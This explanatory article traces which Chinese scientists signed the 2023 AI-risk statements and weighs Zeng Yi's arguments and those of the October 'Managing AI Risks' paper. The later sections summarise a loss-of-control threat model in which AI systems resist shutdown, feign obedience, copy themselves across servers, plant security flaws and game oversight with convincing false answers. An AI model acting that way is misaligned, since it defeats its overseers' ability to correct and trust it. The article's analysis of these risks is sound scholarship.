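# Chinese scientists in the 2023 AI extinction-risk statements and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety

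## The 2023 statements and the Chinese scientists who signed them

In 2023 researchers, company heads and public figures from many countries signed public statements warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm to humanity, some of which mentioned human extinction. Most signers worked in North America and Europe, but a few worked in China. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that those few, by signing international texts and attending international meetings, helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China, though a lower priority than economic growth.

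Between March and October 2023, seven researchers at institutions in mainland China signed five texts in varying combinations: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Gao Qiqi and Zhan Xianyuan. No text has all seven names, or even those of the four best known, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng. A statement that "Chinese scientists warned" of something may therefore be true of only three people and one document.

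English-language lists usually put the surname last, so Zeng Yi appears as Yi Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin as Ya-Qin Zhang. The seven are counted as Chinese because they worked in China, so the count leaves out Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who is on three of the five texts, and Xin Chen, then a doctoral student in Zurich, who is on one.

### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* for the few most powerful systems, which they expect to have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities.

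*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count.

*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk because it also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects or their control over their future. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in October 2023 chose this term. The Chinese version of their statement uses 生存性风险, literally "risk bearing on survival".

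*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is more a possible cause of disaster than a disaster in itself. Bengio and colleagues list extinction as one possible outcome of losing control of autonomous systems, alongside mass loss of life and the marginalization of humanity.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

Technical experts in China had voiced concern about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues. In 2023 these concerns reached a larger audience. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). Companies then hurried to release rival models. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies these systems, announced that he had left Google. In *对话曾毅* ("A Conversation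 with Zeng Yi"), an interview and report in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, Shen (2023) relayed to Chinese readers Hinton's explanation that he had once thought the danger remote but now thought it serious and fairly near.

The first of the five texts was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers asked all laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, an American non-profit, dates the letter 22 March, while *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), a survey by Zeng's team at the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, dates it 29 March. Shen writes that it appeared at the end of the month, backed by more than a thousand specialists and executives, including Zeng.

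The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit based in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center explained on the same page that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice worries about the gravest risks, and a short statement would let experts see how many of their colleagues shared them. The list of signatories therefore matters at least as much as the wording.

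Nothing comparable followed until October, and then three texts came out close together. From 18 to 20 October, scientists from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. On 18 October, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. The same month, 24 authors published the October paper, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a short article on the dangers of autonomous AI and what companies and governments should do about them. A revised version appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

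On 30 October, campaigners announced an open letter calling for an international treaty with limits on the computing power used to train AI models. The campaign's press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (PRWeb, 2023), lists Zeng near the top of its notable signatories. On 31 October, the Ditchley group published a joint statement in English and Chinese. Its recommendations included red lines that would force the shutdown of any system crossing them. The statement is now also called the *IDAIS-Oxford Statement* (2023), after the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series that began with the Ditchley meeting.

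The AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) counted 28 countries, including China, that agreed to the summit's declaration. The treaty campaigners and the Ditchley scientists each opened their press release by mentioning the summit, and the October texts were meant to reach ministers before it began. The spring letters could not have had that aim because they were written before any such meeting was expected.

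### The seven signatories

**Andrew Yao** (姚期智), the most eminent scientist of the seven, is the only person in China with a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2023 he was dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Singer and colleagues note that graduates of the institute's undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. He put his name to two texts in 2023, the October paper and the Ditchley statement.

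**Zhang Ya-Qin** (张亚勤), a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was in 2023 a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. The Center for AI Safety listed him near the top of the May statement's signatories, directly ahead of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that he and Yao both signed that declaration in London this year.

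**Xue Lan** (薛澜) works on policy and does not run a laboratory. In 2023 he was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and of its Schwarzman College, whose master's students come mostly from abroad. He also sat on the expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. Of the 2023 statements, he signed only the October paper, as an author.

**Zeng Yi** (曾毅) signed more of these texts than anyone else in the group of seven. He was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he ran a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. He was also founding director of two small centres, the Center for Long-term AI and the institute's own International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. In May 2019 he led the team that published the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles, according to *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*,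 a copy of his Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. By the spring of 2023 he belonged to UNESCO's expert group on the ethics of AI, and in July he briefed the UN Security Council. The treaty campaigners called him China's leading expert on AI safety and governance, which was a promotional description.

**Zhang HongJiang** (张宏江) signed the Ditchley statement as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. He signed none of the other texts whose full list of names is short enough to check. At the academy's prestigious annual conference in 2024, several Chinese panelists supported creating a Chinese AI safety institute.

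**Gao Qiqi** (高奇琦) is a political scientist who in 2023 was dean of the Political Science Institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. Like Xue, he sat on the expert committee and appears only on the October paper. Neither man is a computer scientist, so that paper's Chinese authors were not all AI engineers.

**Zhan Xianyuan** (詹仙园), an assistant professor at Tsinghua, was the most junior of the seven. The May statement is the only text he is on record as signing.

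### Who signed what

The table shows whether each person signed each text. Each "yes" or "no" is based on a list of names or on a count made at publication. A question mark means that nobody has established whether the person signed.

| | Pause letter, March | May statement, at release | October paper | Treaty letter, October | Ditchley statement, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | ? | no | yes | ? | yes |
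| Zhang Ya-Qin | ? | yes | yes | ? | yes |
| Xue Lan | ? | no | yes | ? | no |
| Zeng Yi | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Zhang HongJiang | ? | no | no | ? | yes |
| Gao Qiqi | ? | no | yes | ? | no |
| Zhan Xianyuan | ? | yes | no | ? | no |

The Ditchley column is the best documented. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research group at Berkeley, lists all 19 signatories, four of whom held posts in mainland China. Xue is not on the list. Singer and colleagues credit him with signing two of the first three IDAIS statements, so those must be the later two, from Beijing and Venice.

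The evidence for who wrote the October paper is nearly as firm. That autumn, *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, listed Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao among the paper's 24 authors. The *Science* version has 25 authors, with the same four Chinese names. Co-authors also take responsibility for several pages of argument, whereas the May statement committed its signers to a single sentence.

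On 31 May, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signers of the May statement: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhan. The Center for AI Safety has added names since, and its current list includes a fourth researcher at a mainland institution, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. He is listed a few lines below Zhan, directly after Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics company HTC. Neither man appears in that part of the list in a copy of the page from 31 May 2023. Together with TechNode's count, this makes it very likely that Jianyi Zhang signed after the release. Singer and colleagues write that "leading Chinese academics and industry leaders" joined the statement in May 2023. The three signers at release were all university or academy researchers, so the phrase fits only if Zhang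 Ya-Qin's years at Baidu count as industry.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer of its statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. A name on the pause letter is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can add one through a form on the page. The letter has 31,810 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute gives an address for people whose names are there by mistake. Zeng's signature is secure because he defended it to Shen in an interview. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, also lists him as a signer of both the March and May texts.

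The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* named several people in mainland China and Hong Kong who signed the March letter in addition to Zeng. They included Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis, and Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong. Ngan talked to the newspaper about students using ChatGPT for their assignments. People signed the letter for quite different reasons, and few of these signers appear in later accounts of Chinese thinking on extinction.

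Of the seven people in the table, only Zhang Ya-Qin is on the May statement, the October paper and the Ditchley statement. Zeng is on every text except the October paper. Yao's prestige did the most for the Ditchley meeting's standing in China. He did not sign the May statement, with its bare claim about extinction, and no one has shown that he signed the pause letter. By October, however, he had co-written a paper that treats extinction as one possible result of losing control of AI.

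Zeng defended the March and May texts in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an essay from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance in the first week of June. He wrote that they were attempts to find a steady path for AI and were not meant to hold it back, but conceded that perhaps only a minority had signed.

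## What a signature on the pause, extinction and treaty letters endorsed

By signing the pause letter, Zeng Yi asked laboratories to halt one kind of work for six months. By signing the May statement, he ranked extinction from AI among the world's gravest dangers, and by signing the treaty letter in October, he asked governments to negotiate limits on the training of AI models. Of these three texts, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan are on record as signing only the May statement, so on paper they endorsed far less than Zeng did.

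### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signers had no part in drafting it and first heard of it when the institute asked for their names, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They could only sign or decline the text as written, and it covers a lot.

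Signers of the pause letter agreed that AI systems able to compete with humans can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including the builders, can understand, predict or reliably control. The letter also contains four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction", although the question about replacement comes close. Someone who worried mainly about jobs or false information could sign it in good conscience.

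Signers of the pause letter called for a six-month halt that would begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the halt quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit compliance. The signers also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

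The pause letter's signatories did not ask for an end to AI research in general, and companies could keep selling existing products. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". When people pointed this out, the Future of Life Institute answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It added that the pause would affect only a very small pool of developers, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

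The pause letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a laboratory still working towards that level had nothing to stop. A Chinese scientist could consistently sign it and still want Chinese companies to close the gap with OpenAI, as long as he did not want them to train something stronger than GPT-4 during the pause.

Signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong had mixed reasons for signing. The South China Morning Post interviewed several of them in April 2023. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, came closest to expressing a fear of losing control of AI. He said people had thought they had decades or even centuries before AI outgrew them, but really had "a couple of years". He thought it foolish simply to pray that a smarter AI would keep its compassion for humans. But his remedy had little to do with the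 letter's. He wanted to use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse, a shared virtual world, and "coach it to be good".

Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, signed to support the security concerns the letter raised. He hoped for a better system to coordinate big companies' work on large language models, and he expected GPT-4 and its successors to raise productivity and eliminate many jobs. He said he did not agree with everything in the letter, but the newspaper did not report which parts he rejected. Zhao Yaxiong, a former Amazon employee who ran the software start-up Tricorder Observability, was troubled that people had begun asking ChatGPT to grade research papers on chatbots, because it meant that AI was already judging human work.

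Alfonso Ngan's concern was the most local. The University of Hong Kong was asking students not to use the technology for one semester while it settled its position. "We're not banning this forever," he said. The letter similarly called for a brief stop, with the time used to make rules. None of these signers mentioned extinction in the published article.

The institute accepted such differences. Not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", and it did not think full consensus possible. Even Bengio, whom it had consulted on the drafting, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had found it appropriate to sign in order to alert the public to the need to slow down. Zeng took the demand more literally and thought it too weak. He told Shen that the six-month pause was necessary, but only a proposal, a period worth trying. It would be much better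 than no preparation, he said, but too short to think the risks through and guard against them.

The pause letter at first carried fake signatures, because someone shared it on social media before the institute meant to publish it and others then maliciously added names. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, reported that Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, were listed without their agreement. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also listed. According to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirmed that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake.

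By 31 March the Future of Life Institute said that it had improved its process and that every signatory at the top of the list was genuine, but this assurance did not cover the thousands of names lower down. Its site now describes two levels of checking. Every published name passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. A "verified" name also requires direct contact with the person or a public declaration of having signed. It is unclear whether anyone applied these checks to the names of March 2023. Zeng meets the stricter standard because he explained his signature to a newspaper, as do the signers who spoke to the South China Morning Post. Without similar confirmation, a Chinese name on the list is weak evidence that the person signed.

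### The May statement

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Signatories accept that AI carries some risk of extinction, that reducing it deserves priority worldwide, and that it belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

The one-sentence extinction statement gives no probability, date, policy or account of how AI might kill everyone. The word "alongside" doesn't necessarily make AI risk equal in priority to the other risks in the statement. Signers endorsed only the statement, but the Center for AI Safety went further in its press release, under a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wrote there that the dangers of future AI needed the same level of effort as the world had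 put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks told the New York Times that the May statement was short because "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" "dilutes the message". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the center wanted to unite experts who were generally worried about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. The pause letter had proposed a range of interventions, and few people at the leading laboratories had signed it, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May statement.

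Hendrycks also wanted to correct a belief, common even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" were worried. Many had told him of their concerns in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The Center for AI Safety said it hoped to create "common knowledge," which in the strict sense means that people know something, know that others know it, and know that those others know it too. The center publicized the variety of its signers for the same reason, and its press release lists "AI professors from Chinese universities" as a category of notable signatory.

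The center confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, which avoided the forgeries that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. Its list includes both Altman and Gates. Confirming the signatures did not establish what each signer believed, however. Two days after the release, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, although he had signed. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously without panic, and had thought it "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

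Schneier's beliefs contradicted the extinction statement, since nobody can consistently give priority to reducing a risk he thinks does not exist. Many other beliefs are compatible with it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, for example, could sign, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to rank the danger with pandemics.

An opponent of a pause can also sign the extinction statement. Roose noted that many of the laboratory heads who signed it were racing to build the technology faster than their competitors. Altman favoured government licences for makers of the largest models and an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both measures would regulate the work while it continued.

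Signing the May statement does not, on its face, conflict with wanting China to develop AI faster, because the statement mentions neither the speed of development nor any country. The two would conflict if the signatory also believed that faster development raised the risk of extinction and wanted nothing done to offset it. A scientist can consistently want both faster progress and much more work on safety, even if critics doubt that he can have both. The signatures of Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan are therefore no evidence of what either man thought about a pause, or about how quickly Chinese companies should move.

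Critics objected to this looseness. A professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, argued that such wording was bound to create alarm, and that the drafters should say more specifically what worried them. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asked why the signers had singled out extinction when the world was still in a pandemic and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They had to guess at the signers' beliefs, which the statement left out, and suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, AI's more urgent harms deserved more weight.

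If the purpose was to count worried experts, as in Hendrycks's account, a short text has an advantage. Every signer endorsed the same small claim, so the names can be added up. With a longer text, a missing name might have meant only that the person disliked one of the proposals. The Columbia Journalism Review likewise attributed the brevity to the signers' disagreement about what the threat might look like and how to stop it. The list is good evidence that many prominent researchers would publicly call extinction from AI a serious problem, allowing for occasional exceptions such as Schneier. It is close to useless as evidence of how likely they thought extinction was or what they wanted done.

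The count is less informative about China. Three of the signers at release were from the mainland, fewer than one in a hundred. But the center had first shown the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. Because the list grew through contacts, it is not a representative sample of opinion, and the small Chinese share may reflect whom the organisers and early signers knew as much as what people in China thought. Zeng's team separately asked Chinese respondents about a pause.

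A short statement can still make a specific demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in autumn 2025, calls in thirty words for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Someone who wants to build superintelligence as soon as possible could sign the May statement without contradiction, but not this one. The center could have made a definite demand in its 22 words, but chose wording that more people could agree on.

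### The treaty letter

The October letter returned to making demands, calling on governments to agree to an international treaty to reduce potentially catastrophic risks from AI, including misuse and loss of control. The treaty would mainly aim to prevent an "unchecked escalation" in what AI systems can do, while keeping their benefits.

*Urging an International AI Treaty* suggests four components for a treaty. The most consequential is a worldwide limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single model. Governments would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Countries would also pool money and expertise in an AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Developers could use AI models with capabilities within estimated safe limits through programming interfaces, which would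 weaken the incentive to join a dangerous race. An international commission would monitor compliance.

The campaigners left the programming interfaces out of their press release. They added a request that governments set up a working group at the Bletchley summit to draft a blueprint for the treaty, and compared the commission's role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tolga Bilge, a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen, led the initiative with a few colleagues, several of them forecasters, so the letter's authority came almost entirely from its signatories.

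Zeng's signature is well attested because the release distributed by PRWeb includes two comments from him, which the campaigners described as on the record. One is about the unpredictable ways AI might cause catastrophe. In the other, he calls for "global consensus, and global actions all together", beginning with the major AI powers and leading researchers and companies. He wanted them to share how to develop and deploy AI that puts safety first, "leaving no one behind".

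Neither comment mentions a limit on computation or a compliance commission. Other signers were also selective. Bengio spoke of requiring companies to show that systems above some level of computing power were safe, a milder rule than a ceiling. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that no letter is perfect and praised the idea of a CERN for AI. Because the letter offers its components as suggestions, all three could endorse a treaty without committing to every item.

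Even so, the treaty letter is harder than the May statement to reconcile with wanting China to develop AI as fast as it can. The proposed limit would apply to any model trained anywhere and would tighten over time. A Chinese laboratory that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have carried on as before during the six months of the pause letter, but under the treaty it would eventually have reached the same limit as OpenAI.

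## Why these scientists thought AI could endanger humanity

None of those three texts reveals much about its signers' reasoning. Zeng Yi published his own in June 2023 and took a revised version to the UN Security Council in July. He thought the AI of 2023 was dangerous because it understood nothing. The October paper, which had four Chinese authors, started from an almost opposite view of the technology. Its authors worried most about future systems that would be far more capable and would act on their own.

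### Zeng's long-term argument

In his essay on the May statement, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng divided the existential risk from AI into a long-term and a short-term concern. The long-term concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A superintelligence might be so much smarter than people that it viewed them as people view ants. It would compete with them for resources, which might threaten human survival. Zeng wrote that "many believe" this, without quite presenting it as his own view.

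Zeng gave a different version on 18 July, when he and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke to the UN Security Council as invited briefers (*Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). In the text of his briefing, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he said that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. The text does not mention ants or resources.

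People destroy ants' nests when they want the land, without giving the ants a thought, and this is closer to what Zeng described than deliberate extermination is. But ants remain abundant, so the comparison makes a better case that people would permanently lose their say over the planet than that they would all die.

The version Zeng gave the Council is harder to rebut because it does not assume that AI would be hostile to people or compete with them. It assumes only that a system becomes so powerful that human survival depends on what it does, and that it has no reason to care whether people survive. A critic can still deny that anyone will build such a system, or say that engineers could give it the right goals. Zeng told the Council that his team's preliminary research suggested that people may instead need to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment. He did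 not explain the connection, but a superintelligence that learned from human conduct would presumably see few examples of the strong protecting the weak.

He developed the idea in later, undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. In them he says that aligning AI with human values is very challenging, but that aligning humans with a future they share with AI is harder still, because human minds evolve slowly. Most Western work on alignment tries to change AI, while Zeng wants to change people as well. But treating animals more kindly would not by itself give a superintelligence a reason to follow our example, and it would not end a contest over resources.

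### Zeng's short-term argument

Zeng thought the long-term danger might be manageable if research on it began at once, and he called the short-term danger much more pressing. He reasoned from the view that present AI is an information-processing tool that only seems intelligent, as he explained to Shen in May. A chatbot, he said, has no concept of "I", so it cannot tell itself from others, put itself in another person's place or feel empathy. If someone types that they are unhappy, it asks how it can cheer them up only because it has found a connection between pieces of text.

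From this he inferred two dangers, neither of which requires AGI. The first is that AI makes mistakes people cannot predict. When an operation threatens human lives, the system does not understand what life and death are, and people may not notice in time. The second is that AI can exploit human weaknesses. It can aggravate hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding, and it can control lethal autonomous weapons, against which people are physically very vulnerable. Malicious or careless users make both dangers worse, and networks can spread the damage across the world.

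Shen's article contains some evidence for both dangers. RealAI, a safety company that grew out of Tsinghua University, had just made Meta's image-segmentation model fail by adding a few adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. People had already used chatbots to write targeted phishing emails, and the newest software could copy a person's features from three seconds of material. These cases show that AI makes strange mistakes and helps people deceive each other, but they are far from threatening human survival.

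Zeng told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. The short-term claim is doubtful. Disinformation might help to start a war, but even a nuclear war might leave survivors. An autonomous weapon kills only the people it can reach. Zeng did not explain how errors or quarrels could kill everyone. The most plausible route to extinction involves nuclear weapons, which he mentioned near the end of his briefing, when he said that humans should always make the final decision on their use.

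Zeng's own standard was looser than the word "extinction" suggests. In the June essay he listed what AI has in common with pandemics and nuclear war: all three are hard to predict accurately, have wide effects, concern the interests of all humankind and can kill on a large scale. A danger can meet all four conditions and leave most people alive. These conditions gave Zeng a reasonable case for ranking present AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but a much weaker one for saying that it could end humanity.

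The UN's meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the extinction risk in both the short and long term to people having found no protection against AI's use of human weakness. The briefing gives that reason only for the short term.

Yoshua Bengio set out the more usual Western argument two months later in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He distinguished malicious use of AI, unintended harm from AI as a tool (such as discrimination and political polarisation), and loss of control, typically when a system acquires a strong goal of preserving itself. He concentrated on malicious use and loss of control. Zeng's short-term argument also covers malicious use, but it treats unintended harm from a mindless tool as a possible threat to human survival too. Because it doesn't depend on a machine trying to preserve itself, it avoids the objection to Bengio's loss-of-control argument that a chatbot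 can't want anything.

Shen reported that many technical people regarded ChatGPT as a "high-tech parrot" and so did not think the situation critical. Zeng agreed that it was a parrot but drew the opposite conclusion, because people were already trying to replace human decision-makers with such tools, which cannot bear responsibility for a decision. On this view, how dangerous a system is depends on the job people give it as well as on its abilities, and much of the danger is avoidable because people can decline to give it that job.

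Most of his requests to the Security Council follow from this. He asked that AI not make decisions that directly lead to killing or conduct negotiations between countries. Human control of weapons has to be effective, which means not giving operators more information than they can process. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", because there is no "I" in them and the phrase misleads people about what they are dealing with.

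Liang Zheng, deputy dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue headed, was more hopeful in the same newspaper report. He described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and acting once it exists is often too late or too expensive. He said people had escaped this dilemma many times. Cars, for example, had brakes before they were sold in large numbers, and more than a century after the car's invention people were still making it safer with devices such as airbags. But Liang conceded that AI was moving "too fast", and Zeng also told Shen that generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. Liang's objection is stronger against the short-term argument than the long-term one, because people can learn from an accident that most of them survive.

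In June, Zeng proposed both a Global AI Safety Committee, with every country taking part, and extreme testing of AI systems for any possibility that they threaten human survival. He did not say what powers the committee would have. In July, he suggested that the Security Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, arguing that experts could more easily agree on scientific and technical questions and then advise member states. These proposals are mild for a danger he called nearly impossible to predict and control. He told the Council he was quite sure it could not solve the problem that day.

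### The October paper's argument

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) begins with how quickly AI had improved. In 2019 GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later AI systems could write software and produce photorealistic scenes on demand. The paper gives several reasons to expect rapid progress to continue. Technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. They were also developing new techniques and using AI to automate some of the programming and data collection needed to build better AI, so progress in AI would speed up further progress.

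They saw no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and concluded that people must take seriously the possibility that general-purpose AI will outperform humans in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". AI systems can work faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" did not predict that AI progress would stay rapid. It acknowledged that AI still lacked important capabilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. A thousandfold increase in spending also does not guarantee a comparable increase in ability. The paper still argued for acting early, because the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and for AI decades could be too long. If safety takes longer to achieve than capability, even a moderate chance of rapid progress would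 justify starting on safety first.

Speed alone does not make AI dangerous. The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Companies are building autonomous AI, which can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not autonomous, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and use other software.
2. Some of these systems will pursue undesirable goals. Malicious people may build such goals in. Well-meaning developers may do so by accident, because nobody knows how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex values, and competition tempts them to skimp on testing.
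3. A capable system with the wrong goal could protect and advance it by gaining people's trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers and copying itself across servers. AI already writes much of the world's computer code, so it could also insert security flaws and exploit them later.
4. People may then lose control irreversibly, and cybercrime, manipulation and other harms could escalate, at worst to extinction.

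The third step is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. This strikes most newcomers as science fiction, but it does not depend on machines having human ambitions. The authors cited a 2017 paper on an "off-switch game", which three of them had co-written, and a 2021 paper whose title states its result, "Optimal policies tend to seek power". That result is a theorem about agents that pursue their goals perfectly. Trained neural networks do not, so the theorem explains how the danger could arise but does not show that real systems will behave this way.

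"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", published in October, also describes how humans could lose control of AI without any scheming on its part. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions will fall behind those that do not, so they may hand over critical roles one by one. Zeng had a similar concern about tools taking the place of decision-makers, but he feared that people would trust AI too much, rather than that competition would leave them little choice.

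Making AI more capable will not, in their view, solve all of this. Some problems may get worse. They named five areas for research:

- **Oversight and honesty.** More capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in testing, for example by producing false but convincing answers.
- **Robustness.** AI behaves unpredictably in new situations.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers can test large models only by trial and error and need to understand their inner workings.
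- **Risk evaluation.** Developers discover unforeseen abilities during training or even well after release, and need to detect hazardous ones earlier.
- **Emerging challenges.** Future systems might learn to feign obedience or exploit weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms, failures that in 2023 existed only in theoretical models.

They wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and they wanted governments to register models and inspect the most powerful ones. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and to pause it in response to worrying capabilities. The paper's Chinese authors thus endorsed a pause that would begin when an AI system showed a dangerous ability, whereas the pause letter had called for an immediate one.

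Sceptics disputed several parts of the argument. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was once chief scientist at Baidu, said the same month that talk of AI as an existential threat was vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a review of the research, records the view that there had been little progress towards the kinds of AI system others feared, and the less familiar objection that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic.

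This last objection addresses the weakest step in the argument. The October paper described in detail how a system might escape control, but went from there to extinction in three sentences. It mentioned that AI could threaten people with biological weapons, and a system that had both control of such weapons and a reason to use them could plausibly kill almost everyone. The paper did not explain why a system would want to. Its argument makes loss of control credible and extinction possible, but does not show that loss of control would usually lead to extinction. It is a stronger argument for extinction risk than Zeng's short-term one, because a capable system that resists correction could prevent people from recovering as they do from most disasters, but it depends on technology that did not yet exist.

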